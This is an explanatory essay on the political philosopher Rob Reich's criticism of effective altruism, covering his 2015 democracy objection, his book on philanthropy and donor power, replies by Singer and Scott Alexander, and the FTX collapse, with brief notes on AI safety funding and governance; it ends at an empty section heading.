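# Rob Reich's critique of effective altruism and its influence on AI safety

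## What is effective altruism, and what is Rob Reich's connection to it?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. Its members compare charities, careers and whole fields of work by how much each dollar or hour achieves, then put their own money and time into the options that achieve the most. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to highly effective charities. MacAskill (2019) writes in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people chose the name in December 2011 while they were setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism.

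Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, has criticised effective altruism for more than a decade, mainly for giving democracy too little weight and rich donors too much. He is not Robert Reich, the former US Labor Secretary, although *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group* (Pinney, 2026), in Stanford's student newspaper, called him by that name. The former Labor Secretary attacked the movement in *A grotesque distortion of philanthropy* after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and readers often attribute his attacks to the Stanford philosopher.

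### Singer's wish-granting example

In July 2015, the magazine Boston Review published a forum on effective altruism. Peter Singer, the Princeton philosopher whose work inspired much of the movement, wrote the lead essay. HistPhil's *In The Boston Review* (2015) lists Reich among the respondents, along with the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton.

One of Singer's examples was Miles Scott, a five-year-old who had been through three years of chemotherapy for leukemia and whose greatest wish was to be "Batkid". In 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a charity for seriously ill children, arranged for him to ride around San Francisco in a Batmobile and rescue a damsel in distress while 20,000 people watched. The foundation would not disclose the cost, so Singer used its average of $7,500 per wish. Gunther's *What's not to like about Effective Altruism?* reproduces the passage in which Singer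 says that the same sum could save at least three children's lives if spent on protecting families from malaria. Singer names the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, as a better place for the money.

Singer argues that saving a life matters more than granting a wish by asking whether Scott's parents would have chosen his day as Batkid or a complete cure. They would surely have chosen the cure. That settles the matter for one child, but the conclusion about donations also requires impartiality, the premise that a child in a malarial region counts as much as a child in San Francisco, even though the donor sees one on television and will never learn who the other was. Singer admits that he feels the warm glow too, but he thinks it explains where people give and doesn't justify their choice.

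*Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's own website, now puts the cost of saving a child's life with measures such as bed nets at about $5,500 on average. Singer's conclusion still holds at that price, because the $7,500 spent on a wish would be enough to save one child. The same introduction notes that governments in rich countries will typically spend more than $1 million to save a life, roughly 180 times as much. Gaps of this size are why the choice of charity matters so much to effective altruists.

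### Consequentialism and the movement's definition

Singer ranks the two gifts by their results alone. Consequentialism is the general view that acts and institutions should be judged only by their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* says the view is most prominently applied to whether acts are right. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, measures outcomes by total well-being. Someone who rejects consequentialism might hold that people should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, or that a law needs the consent of the people who live under it, however well it works.

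Many effective altruists are consequentialists. In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey of the movement, which drew 2,513 valid responses, 80.7 percent identified with consequentialism, most often in its utilitarian form. The sample was not random and leaned towards subscribers to the movement's own media, so the figure represents committed members better than it represents everyone who gives on the movement's advice. Effective altruism appeals to consequentialists because they already believe that the right question is which option has the best results, and the movement offers research on that question.

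People can join effective altruism without holding that belief, however. MacAskill defines effective altruism as two projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and using the findings to improve the world. Neither project includes a claim about duty, whereas Singer argues in his essay in Boston Review's *The logic of effective altruism* (2015) that even a minimally acceptable ethical life involves giving up a substantial part of one's spare resources. When MacAskill and colleagues surveyed the movement's leaders in 2015, 80 percent wanted the definition to leave out any obligation to sacrifice. A person who believes in rights, promises and special duties to family can still want to know which malaria charity saves the most lives per dollar, so MacAskill calls the project "consistent with any moral view". MacAskill and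 Pummer's encyclopedia entry, *Effective altruism*, adds that members should do the most good "without violating any side-constraints". Side-constraints are moral limits, such as the ban on theft, that hold even when crossing them would produce a better result.

Still, the definition takes a position on what counts as good. As a first approximation, MacAskill takes the good to be well-being and counts everyone's equally. Two worlds containing the same finite set of people are equally good if the people in one can be matched one-to-one with people in the other who have the same level of well-being. Swapping the levels of well-being of a child in San Francisco and a child in Malawi would therefore leave the total good unchanged. Singer's example depends on this impartiality. By the same test, a democracy and a benevolent dictatorship with identical levels of well-being are equally good, and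 Reich's 2015 objection about democracy starts from this implication.

MacAskill presents the condition as a tentative hypothesis that members may revise. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, the philosopher Alice Crary is not persuaded by claims that the movement has no theoretical commitments, and points to the consequentialist ideas that guide groups such as Giving What We Can. The two positions are closer than they sound, because MacAskill is describing who may take part, while Crary is describing how the organisations choose what to support. A person with no consequentialist beliefs can still end up donating according to a ranking that counts only outcomes.

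### Earning to give, and the turn to AI

The same reasoning applies to careers. Earning to give means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Singer opened his Boston Review essay with a former student who chose Wall Street over academia because he could give more to the poor from a financier's income than from a professor's. Boyer's *Bioethicist Peter Singer Explains Why You Should Make Donations That Save Lives* describes Matt Wage, a Princeton philosophy major who gave up his plans to study at Oxford and took such a job instead.

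MacAskill has made the case by comparing a doctor with a donor. As former Labor Secretary Robert Reich summarizes it, a doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 140 lives over a career, while someone who earned hundreds of millions of dollars and gave much of it away intelligently could save ten times as many. At $5,500 a life, saving 1,400 lives would cost about $7.7 million, so the argument does not depend on a fortune of that size. Reich objects that the calculation ignores the harm to society from making the money and the effect of a profit-driven workplace on a person's values. An effective altruist can count both against the donations, though they are far harder to estimate than a salary or the price of a net.

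The movement's early focus was global poverty, but its method led many members to other causes. They look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, and they weigh the interests of people who do not exist yet impartially too. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. If future generations count as much as the present one, a small reduction in that risk could outweigh a great deal of good done today.

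Artificial intelligence fits this pattern. The fear is that people will lose control of systems far more capable than themselves, and the alignment problem is how to make such systems further human values. *Effective altruism in depth* reports that only a few thousand researchers work on alignment, while hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, are making AI more powerful. Members of the movement helped to start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their prominence has made them a political target. Nolan and Forlini report that in September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" as the Trump administration argued against AI regulation.

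Effective altruists can apply the same arithmetic to AI as to bed nets, but they can't get the same kind of evidence. Researchers can test nets by handing them out in some villages and not in others, then counting the deaths. MacAskill acknowledges that no randomised trial can measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, so effective altruists must rely on theoretical models and argument. Their estimates therefore depend far more on the judgement of whoever makes them.

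### GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

Two organisations have used these ideas to direct large sums of money. One is GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, former hedge fund colleagues, founded in 2007 to find out what charities achieve with donations. It recommends a short list of charities chosen for their cost-effectiveness. More than 150,000 donors have used its research to give over $2 billion, and *Effective altruism in depth* cites an estimate that these gifts have saved 340,000 lives.

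Open Philanthropy began as a project inside GiveWell. GiveWell's recommendations suited donors who wanted strong evidence that a programme worked, while the new project looked for opportunities that this standard would exclude, including scientific research, policy work and reducing catastrophic risks. Its main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation in 2017, led by Karnofsky, while Hassenfeld stayed at GiveWell. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

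Open Philanthropy, GiveWell's offshoot, soon handled more money than GiveWell's individual donors gave. In 2019 MacAskill put individual donations to GiveWell's top charities at over $90 million a year. Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice, was giving away over $200 million a year and had potential assets of $14 billion. Open Philanthropy was mostly deciding how to spend one couple's fortune, while GiveWell publishes advice that thousands of people can follow or ignore.

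### Reich's career

Reich was on GiveWell's board while this happened, serving from 2013 to 2018 according to his curriculum vitae (Reich, 2026). He had worked on education before turning to philanthropy. He taught sixth grade in Houston, earned a doctorate in education and a master's degree in philosophy at Stanford, and joined its faculty in 1998. His early books and articles dealt with schooling in a diverse society. In 2005 he published "A Failure of Philanthropy", which argued that American charity shortchanges the poor and that public policy is partly to blame. Effective altruists would later make the first of these arguments in their own terms.

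Rob Reich co-directed Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society from 2008 to 2025. In 2018 he published *Just Giving*, a book on how philanthropy fails democracy and how it could serve it. He also helped found GivingTuesday, an annual day of donations.

Reich had ties to effective altruism when he answered Singer in 2015, as a trustee of GiveWell. He was also a trustee of Boston Review, the magazine that ran the forum. In an interview about the exchange, he told Gunther that GiveWell does "the best job of evaluating, in a very rigorous way", the charities that reduce human suffering. He credited Singer and his followers with joining a much-needed conversation about whether foundations and nonprofits achieve anything, since big philanthropists in particular face little scrutiny. Reich admires the practice of comparing charities, which Singer's example recommends, but he objects to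 what the comparison leaves out.

Reich's interest in AI began with his students. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Reich (2025) recalled watching record numbers of undergraduates move to computer science in the early 2010s and then into technology companies, with little thought about policy. He began to teach a course on ethics and technology with the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein, and the three wrote *System Error* (2021), about where large technology companies went wrong. In a Time article that year, they blamed Silicon Valley's "optimization mindset", which is similar to effective altruism's commitment to maximising the good.

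Reich now works mainly on AI governance. He prefers that term to "AI policy" because it covers both laws and the professional norms that developers set for themselves. From April 2024 to January 2025 he was a senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body for testing advanced models. In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom chose him as one of four experts to advise on an executive order on AI. Pinney reports that the order provides for independent oversight of AI companies and an emergency shut-off for the most advanced models.

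Many people in Reich's 2025 audience worked at organisations with some link to Open Philanthropy or to effective altruism, and he addressed his criticism to them as friends. He told them that the effective altruists who worried about AI a decade earlier had not been politically shrewd and had talked about the limits of their own knowledge more often than they had acted on those limits. He described his feelings about the movement's members as "a love-hate relationship".

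## Does effective altruism value democracy for its own sake?

In his reply to Singer in the 2015 Boston Review forum, Reich calls effective altruists "unabashed technocrats", in a passage Gunther quotes. Technocracy is rule by experts who hold power because of their knowledge rather than through election. Reich asks whether effective altruists would give democracy "any independent value", and whether they would choose democratic or technocratic rule if they could design social and political arrangements from scratch. He suspects they would not choose democracy.

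### Expert rule from scratch

A short argument leads to that suspicion. Suppose that people should judge institutions only by their effects on well-being. Democracy then has instrumental value, which depends on what it brings about, but no intrinsic value, or value for its own sake. Suppose also that experts would sometimes produce more well-being than voters and the politicians they elect. Anyone free to design institutions should then choose expert rule in those cases.

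An effective altruist who lives in a democracy has good reasons to keep it even if it has no intrinsic value, because overthrowing a government is dangerous and often bloody. Reich's thought experiment starts "from scratch" to exclude the danger of the change and compare only the two systems.

A consequentialist can resist the argument by counting self-government as part of a good outcome. Consequentialists don't have to believe that only well-being matters, although MacAskill's definition of effective altruism includes that view as a working hypothesis. A consequentialist can also deny that experts would do better if they no longer had to face elections. But this is a prediction about politics, and anyone who defends democracy on this ground alone would have to stop defending it if the prediction were wrong.

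### A vote on a health programme

An invented example shows how far these views differ. A district can afford one health programme. Its experts prefer one that would give the residents 120 extra healthy years of life in total, but the residents vote for one that would give them 100. The figures are correct, the residents have seen them, and the experts can overrule the vote.

If only healthy years count, the experts should overrule the vote and gain 20, but overruling it might also lose healthy years. If more than a sixth of the residents stayed away from a programme they had voted against, and the benefit fell in proportion, the experts' choice would yield fewer than 100 healthy years. The vote should then stand, but only because it was evidence that turnout would be poor.

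Someone who values self-government for its own sake sees a loss in overruling the vote, even if every resident took part. One way to account for that loss is to measure it in healthy years. If letting the residents decide is worth 50 healthy years, their programme scores 150 and beats the experts' 120. A stricter view is based on democratic legitimacy, the authority to decide public matters that comes from a process in which those affected have a fair say. On this view, the experts lack that authority however good their programme is. They may publish their figures and ask for another vote, but they may not overrule the result.

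If the experts' programme improved to 200 healthy years, someone who judges only by outcomes would favour it even more strongly. The person who valued self-government at 50 healthy years would now favour it too, as they would at any figure above 150. The believer in legitimacy would still let the vote stand. At 10,000 healthy years, many believers in legitimacy would make an exception for an emergency, and they would then have to explain what counts as an emergency. A person can therefore value democracy for its own sake without having to follow every vote, and may give it too little weight to change many decisions.

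### Singer's reply

Singer answered Reich in a single paragraph at the end of the forum. He called it "no accident" that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, and his followers led the movement for democratic reform in Britain. He argued that democracy helps align the government's interests with those of the governed. Politicians who can lose an election have a reason to serve the public. Experts whom nobody can remove may begin to serve themselves, so those in the invented district who chose the better programme this year might choose the one that employs their friends next year. Singer did not know how many effective altruists thought democracy had intrinsic value, but he guessed that some did and others did not. He said the movement had no party line.

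Bentham's record is good evidence that people who judge institutions by outcomes need not favour technocracy. It doesn't show that they value democracy for its own sake, because Singer explains that record in entirely instrumental terms. His answer to Reich is that effective altruists would choose democracy from scratch as long as it aligned interests better than the alternatives did. By the same reasoning, they would choose a technocracy if someone devised one that aligned interests better still.

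Singer is probably right that effective altruists disagree, but neither he nor Reich offered evidence about how many hold each view. Four in five respondents to Rethink Charity's later survey identified with consequentialism. This makes Reich's suspicion plausible for much of the movement but doesn't prove it, because some of those respondents may count self-government as a good outcome.

The argument from aligned interests also covers only people who can vote. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, defends the movement but points out that the reforms with the largest benefits tend to help those with little or no political power, such as the global poor and future generations. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer benefits that voters can see, even when larger costs fall on people not yet born. He gives the example of drug prices, which most Americans want regulated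 more, although research indicates that price controls reduce spending on new drugs. Freiman also considers whether lawmakers would have better incentives if they were chosen by lottery instead of elected. The proposal isn't technocratic, since a lottery would not put experts in charge, but it does treat elections much as Reich predicted, as one device among several, to keep or replace according to results.

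### Poverty, politics and agency

Reich raised a second objection when Gunther telephoned him about the forum. He said that extreme poverty has political causes, which effective altruists mostly ignore, and is not a matter of "random, arbitrary circumstances". He added that they overlook a lesson of history, "that humans want to feel agency in organizing their own lives". A bed net protects a child from malaria but leaves in place the government that failed to control the disease. The child's village may also have had no say in the decision to send nets.

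Singer discussed political causes in a reply to Deaton, Acemoglu and two other respondents, but not to Reich. He conceded that randomised trials can't test large political reforms, but said effective altruists can still estimate a reform's expected value, which is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A campaign with a 1 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, which is higher than that of a programme certain to save 50. Singer wrote that effective altruists will work for reform whenever it has the higher expected value. He added that sometimes nobody knows the root causes of poverty or how to change them, and then treating the symptoms is the best anyone can do.

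Singer came closest to addressing agency in his reply to Deaton, who had complained that aid programmes don't ask the poor to participate. Singer pointed to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor families. Families can refuse the money or spend it however they like. This is a good answer about each household's choices, but it leaves out the choices a community makes together, including whether it wants the programme at all.

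Singer also claimed that evidence for some better strategy could never refute effective altruism, because effective altruists would then adopt that strategy. In *The Slippery Utilitarian*, a post named after this move, the blogger Ben Kuhn agreed that no such evidence could refute the bare principle that people should improve the world as effectively as possible. But effective altruism is also a group of people who have reached a near-consensus on what the principle implies, and they can be wrong about that. The critics were saying that the group had overlooked promising strategies. Kuhn argued that a proper defence would either show that those strategies were worse than they looked or admit that the group had been wrong.

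In *Framing Criticisms of Effective Altruism*, Freitas-Groff (2015) made a similar distinction in defense of effective altruism. Many critics argue that something is important, that effective altruists ignore it, and that effective altruism is therefore flawed. He replied that if the target is the idea of effective altruism, this argument shows only that effective altruists should pay attention to what they have neglected. His reply works well for the political causes of poverty, which anyone trying to reduce poverty has a reason to study, but less well for democracy. Effective altruists could add self-government to the goods they promote, but people who believe in legitimacy are asking them to accept a limit on what they may decide for others, which is harder to fit into a ranking of goods.

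The movement's practice in 2015 gave both sides some evidence. Luke Muehlhauser commented under Kuhn's post that Open Philanthropy already had programmes on criminal justice reform, immigration and macroeconomic policy. Open Philanthropy also wanted to investigate structural approaches to global poverty, the subject of the critics' complaint, but had decided it lacked the staff.

Freiman has since offered the kind of defence Kuhn asked for. He imagines hundreds of children drowning in an enormous lake while volunteers build a fence around it. The fence already has more than enough builders, or it has so few that one more wouldn't be enough to finish it. In either case, a new volunteer should work as a lifeguard and save several children, even though the missing fence is the root cause of the drownings. Freiman thinks giving to effective charities is like lifeguarding, while most political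 activism is like joining the fence builders.

The analogy fits a single voter in a national election better than it fits Open Philanthropy, which could pay for a good part of the fence. Freiman accepts that effective altruists should contribute to reform when doing so would do the most good. He limits his argument to the duty to benefit others and sets aside other moral reasons for political action. His argument therefore does not address Reich's point about agency, since a person can be rescued efficiently without having had any say.

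### Lechterman on the power of donors

Reich's thought experiment concerned institutions that effective altruists might design, while *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (Lechterman, 2020) exam ​ines the power they already have. Lechterman wrote the article during a fellowship at Stanford and thanks Reich for comments on earlier drafts. He starts from a theory of freedom in which a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power goes unused, so a slave with a kind owner is still unfree. Lechterman argues that aid can create a milder form of the same relationship, which he calls domination. Donors decide what to provide, to whom and for how long, and they can withdraw it when, for example, GiveWell revises its recommendations.

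He also objects to subordination, by which he means giving some people's judgement less weight for arbitrary reasons. Effective altruists fund only projects that meet their own standards of value and cost-effectiveness, and residents lack the bargaining power to contest those standards. The donors' views prevail because the donors are rich, which is no reason to think those views are right. Lechterman argues that even cash grants subordinate a community if a foreign charity bypasses local democratic processes to hand them out, however freely each family can spend its share.

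Lechterman cites Voices of the Poor, a study that interviewed 60,000 people in 50 countries, to answer the objection that equal status is of little use to someone dying of malaria. People in severe poverty tended to describe powerlessness, shame and humiliation as their chief concerns, ahead of physical pain. He concludes that many people would accept a shorter and less comfortable life to be free of some kinds of domination. The interviews are weak evidence for that, because a person can find humiliation the worst part of being poor and still want a bed net. It is easier to accept his more modest claim that donors who pass over a more respectful way of helping owe the recipients an explanation.

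Lechterman also argues that Singer's promise to support political reform creates a new difficulty. Singer's main example was a campaign by the aid charity Oxfam that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers. He estimated a one-year return of 580 percent. Lechterman credits the success to the decades Oxfam spent building its reputation, expertise and local partnerships, and he doubts that donors who demanded a measurable return from every campaign would have funded that work. The government could also reverse the policy in its next budget, which would make the estimated return much less impressive.

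The democratic objection would apply even to a campaign whose effects could be measured perfectly. Thoughtful people disagree about reforms, and wealthy donors can drown out opponents who have less money to publicise their views. The imbalance is worse when the reform is in a poor country, because the residents have to live with the result and have the least money to argue back. Singer's answer on political causes strengthens Reich's complaint about democracy, because money that effective altruists move from bed nets into politics may do more good but also buys them more influence over other people's public decisions.

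Lechterman suggests several ways to reduce the problem but finds none fully satisfying. Donors could treat aid programmes as demonstrations and transfer the ones residents welcome to local authorities, an idea he adapts from Reich's defence of foundations. They could also help poor people organise and speak for themselves, or campaign only against other powerful interests, such as tobacco companies that market cigarettes in developing countries.

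### The debate among effective altruists

Effective altruists have argued about technocracy among themselves. *Technocracy vs populism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responded to a dispute over the paper "Democratising Risk". The post uses "technocracy" in a weaker sense than Reich does, to mean that policymakers follow expert opinion rather than public opinion. Its writer thought effective altruists were pressing for more technocracy without having examined the choice, and noted that experts might promote their own interests and that some people regard equal political power as "an end in itself".

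A reader who had spent years talking to congressional aides and officials in Washington replied that expert advice mostly displaces other expert advice. Elected officials treat it as one input, alongside opinion polls, interest groups and their own party, so an effective altruist who gains influence usually replaces another adviser and doesn't reduce the influence of public opinion. The post's writer found this convincing and stopped regarding technocracy as a crucial question for the movement.

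That reply draws on one person's experience, but it is a believable account of how advisers work in a democracy. It doesn't apply to Reich's thought experiment, in which no voters have authority over the experts, or to cases where effective altruists openly oppose the public. The post's writer mentioned the campaign against cutting Britain's foreign aid budget, when 66 percent of people in one poll supported the cut. Even so, trying to change the majority's mind is ordinary democratic politics, as long as elected politicians still make the decision.

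Another participant, an effective altruist, came close to answering Reich directly. They gave equal political power some value as an end in itself, and let it influence their views on policy in rich countries, where the stakes are relatively low. But they thought it mattered less than preventing mass death or torture, which they took to be at stake in the movement's main causes. Their position resembles that of the person who valued self-government at 50 healthy years. On this view, democracy has independent value, but it will seldom change what effective altruists do because they look for such large problems.

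## When does a billionaire's giving conflict with democracy, and what did FTX show?

Reich's book *Just Giving* (2018) is about philanthropy in general, but its argument matters especially for effective altruism, which gets much of its money from a few very rich people. Someone who spends a fortune on schools, medical research or public debate changes things for people who had no part in the decision. Reich considers this an exercise of power. He thinks citizens should scrutinize big donors as they do other powerful people, though donors mostly receive gratitude.

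### Reich's complaints about big donors

In an interview in Pocket's *Against Big Philanthropy*, Reich called large-scale giving "unaccountable, non-transparent, donor-directed, perpetual, and tax-subsidized". Lack of accountability is the first problem because voters can remove a mayor and customers can leave a company, but neither group can do much about a donor. The introduction to another interview with him, *State-Sponsored Empire Building* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, cites Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, who gave away more than $3 billion in a year while preparing to run for president. More than 50 people then moved from his philanthropic organisation to his campaign.

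American foundations must publish a list of their grants, but their trustees don't have to explain why they chose those grants or report whether they worked. The founder sets a foundation's purposes, and the law can protect them long after the founder dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024), which Reich wrote with Lechterman and the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings, cites John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century objection that permanent endowments let the dead rule the living. Mill wanted time limits on them.

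Reich judges a gift by whether it supports a flourishing democracy. He thinks the public should welcome some gifts and resist others, such as a donation to a police department to pay for an officer on the donor's own block.

### What the tax relief is worth

Americans can often deduct charitable gifts from their taxable income. Each deducted dollar saves more for people who pay a higher tax rate, which Reich and his co-authors call the "upside-down effect". Under the rules Reich criticised in 2018, donors also had to itemise, which means listing their deductible expenses instead of taking a fixed standard deduction. Most Americans take the standard deduction, so most got no tax benefit from their gifts.

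The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in 2025, changed the rules from 2026. People who take the standard deduction can also deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a married couple. People who itemise can deduct only the part of their giving above 0.5 percent of their income, and each deducted dollar saves them at most 35 cents, even if their top tax rate is 37 percent.

Suppose two single people each give 5 percent of their income in cash in 2026. The rich donor earns $2 million, gives $100,000 and has enough other deductions to itemise anyway. The first $10,000 of the gift is not deductible, and the other $90,000 saves the donor 35 cents on the dollar, or $31,500. The ordinary donor earns $60,000, gives $3,000 and takes the standard deduction. This donor can still deduct $1,000 of the gift at a top tax rate of 12 percent, which saves $120. The Treasury covers 31.5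 percent of the rich donor's gift and 4 percent of the ordinary donor's. Under the 2018 rules it would have covered 37 percent and nothing, so the new law has narrowed the gap but left most of it.

The rich donor can save even more tax by giving shares. If the shares cost almost nothing and are now worth $100,000, selling them would mean paying up to $23,800 in federal tax and keeping $76,200. Giving them away avoids that tax and still saves $31,500. The donor ends up $44,700 worse off than by selling, and the charity receives $100,000.

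The public loses the tax revenue, and rich donors largely decide which causes benefit. Data from 2005 show that high-income households gave a much smaller share of their donations to religious and basic-needs organisations than households in general did. One remedy is a tax credit at the same rate for everyone. A 25 percent credit would return $25,000 to a rich donor who gives $100,000 and $750 to an ordinary donor who gives $3,000, so the causes of the rich would still get far more public money. The political theorist Ryan Pevnick has also suggested vouchers of equal value for every citizen, which would remove that difference.

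Effective altruists have a partial answer to this complaint. Reich and his co-authors accept that the bias towards rich donors would be less objectionable if the money went mainly to people in need. A subsidy for bed nets is easier to defend than a subsidy for an opera house, though the donor still decides how to spend it.

### Why a democracy might want foundations

Reich defends philanthropy as well as criticising it. Stanford PACS, the centre he co-directed, distinguishes the purposes of ordinary giving and of foundations in its summary of the book. Ordinary giving should decentralise how public goods are provided. An elected government tends to pay for what most voters want, while small gifts from many people can support a minority's theatre or a campaign that officials dislike. Foundations can also decentralise, but they follow the tastes of the rich. Reich therefore finds this case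 for them inconclusive, though he thinks it plausible because a check on official opinion by the wealthy may be better than none.

His stronger case for foundations is the discovery argument. Societies need to try out new policies, and some experiments take decades and may fail. Politicians avoid them because they need results before the next election, and companies avoid them because investors want a return. A foundation's trustees face neither voters nor customers, so they can wait and risk failure. If an experiment succeeds, the public can decide through its elected government whether to adopt it. Andrew Carnegie's libraries worked somewhat like this. He paid for the buildings only if a town agreed to support the library from its taxes.

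Under the discovery argument, a foundation's lack of accountability is an advantage only if the foundation takes such risks and lets the public judge the results. The argument doesn't justify paying for a concert hall at the founder's old university. Within effective altruism, it applies better to Open Philanthropy's grants for scientific research than to GiveWell, whose preference for proven programmes leaves little to discover.

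Chiara Cordelli would give donors less freedom than Reich does. She argues that whatever people own beyond what they would have in a just society isn't morally theirs, so they should use it to help the worst off and have no say over where it goes. Libertarians would give donors more freedom, because they see a gift as a voluntary exchange that the state should leave alone. But many of them agree with Reich about the tax deduction, because it takes money from some people to subsidise the choices of others.

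Reich's position has also developed. In a 2024 chapter, he and Saunders-Hastings argue that foundations should give the people they affect more of a say, partly because local knowledge improves results and partly to respect those people's autonomy. Some theorists propose letting residents vote on part of a foundation's budget, or holding forums where poor people around the world could discuss how donors should spend aid. These ideas would answer much of the democratic complaint, but they are in tension with the discovery argument that foundations are valuable because they are free to try things nobody has asked for.

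### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2020) is the best-known attack on Reich's *Just Giving*. Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, takes passages from the book and replaces "charity" with "books", which turns them into a solemn warning about authors. Authors are richer than average and unelected, they deduct their editors' fees from their taxes, and their opinions may influence people for centuries after they die. Alexander then explains that most of the sentences are Reich's. He argues that if the same words can be used to condemn writing a book, they could be used to condemn almost any private activity, and that democracy is compatible with private individuals doing as they like.

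Alexander admits that one part of the parody is unfair. Dead authors have influence only if living people choose to read them, while the law enforces a foundation's founding documents whether or not anyone still agrees with them. The comparison of tax deductions is also weak. Income tax falls on profit, so an author can deduct an editor's fee as a cost of earning that profit, but a gift to a museum isn't a cost of earning anything.

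Reich replied in the comments and called the review funny and "willfully obtuse". He suggested sending a charity some of your writing, then some money, and seeing which gets a call back. He also pointed out that abolishing every tax subsidy would leave the donor's power intact. His reply shows that the parody goes wrong because a charity that turns down its main funder may have to dismiss its staff, whereas readers can put down a book without consequence.

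The parody works better as a complaint about tone. Alexander writes that "nothing in the book is wrong" and agrees that foundations are useful for experiments and for representing a wider range of interests. He objects that Reich hints throughout the book that philanthropy is sinister, only to conclude that it is acceptable with better rules. Reich said the critical tone was justified because current policy on tax, perpetuity and transparency is indefensible. The two agree on most conclusions but disagree about whether private giving needs a public justification.

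One of Alexander's readers asked Reich how he personally loses when the Treasury does. Reich answered that citizens get a fraction of the benefit of public spending and can hold officials to account in elections, but have no standing to affect how someone else gives. The reader replied that a single vote changes nothing, and that persuading one philanthropist is easier than persuading a majority of voters. Persuading the philanthropist may be easier for a well-connected person with a good argument, but a philanthropist can refuse to listen to anyone, while a politician who ignores enough people loses office. Reich's point about standing still holds, although that standing gives most individuals less influence than he implies.

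### The argument from high stakes

Another defence of effective altruist donors accepts that their giving is undemocratic. Even philosophers who value democracy for its own sake usually make an exception for grave injustice. Thomas Christiano, for example, defends an equal say on most questions but also judges democratic institutions by whether they protect basic liberties and an economic minimum. High stakes instrumentalism is the view that people should use an undemocratic procedure when it would prevent errors that grave and the democratic one would not.

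Suppose Bill Gates decides alone to spend $1 million on vaccines for poor countries. If American voters controlled the money, they would probably spend much of it on farm subsidies, the armed forces or income support at home, and children would die of diseases the vaccines could have prevented. Defenders of effective altruist donors conclude that Gates's unequal power is no objection to the gift. They don't extend this defence to donors who pay for concert halls or attacks on climate science.

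The argument is strongest on whose democracy counts. The people who die of malaria have no vote in American elections, so letting American voters control the money would not give those people a say either. But the same point supports giving recipients some control over the money, as Reich and Saunders-Hastings propose. A law could also reserve a fund for global health and let a public body choose the programmes. If such an arrangement would save as many lives, high stakes don't justify leaving the decision to one donor.

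The exception also has no clear boundary. A slightly more efficient national budget might save some lives, and if that is enough to overrule voters, little is left of democracy. The argument could also justify seizing the fortunes of billionaires who build concert halls and spending the money on vaccines, which few of its supporters intend. In practice, the donor usually decides whether the stakes are high enough. Reich can accept that some gifts are worth making without democratic approval and still ask who checks the donor's judgement.

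### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met MacAskill. He was interested in protesting against factory farming, but MacAskill encouraged him to earn to give. Tiku (2022), in *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*, reports that the first hires at Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, came from effective altruism, and that its first $50 million in funding came through a contact in the movement. He later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022, 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, introduced him on its podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects.

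In February 2022 Bankman-Fried announced the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and hoped to reach $1 billion. That $1 billion was about five times Good Ventures' yearly giving, as reported in Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022).

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange could not pay them. Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to cover Alameda's debts, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Beaty and Gamboa (2022), in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*, report that the Future Fund's leaders resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, warning that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable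 to honor". The news organisation ProPublica had received a third of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation for reporting on pandemic preparedness, and learned that the rest was on hold.

Reich appears not to have published any comment on FTX's collapse, and the 2024 encyclopedia entry he co-wrote mentions only that Bankman-Fried earned to give, reportedly met with MacAskill and was convicted. Applying Reich's theory to FTX therefore requires inference.

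### Fraud and dependence

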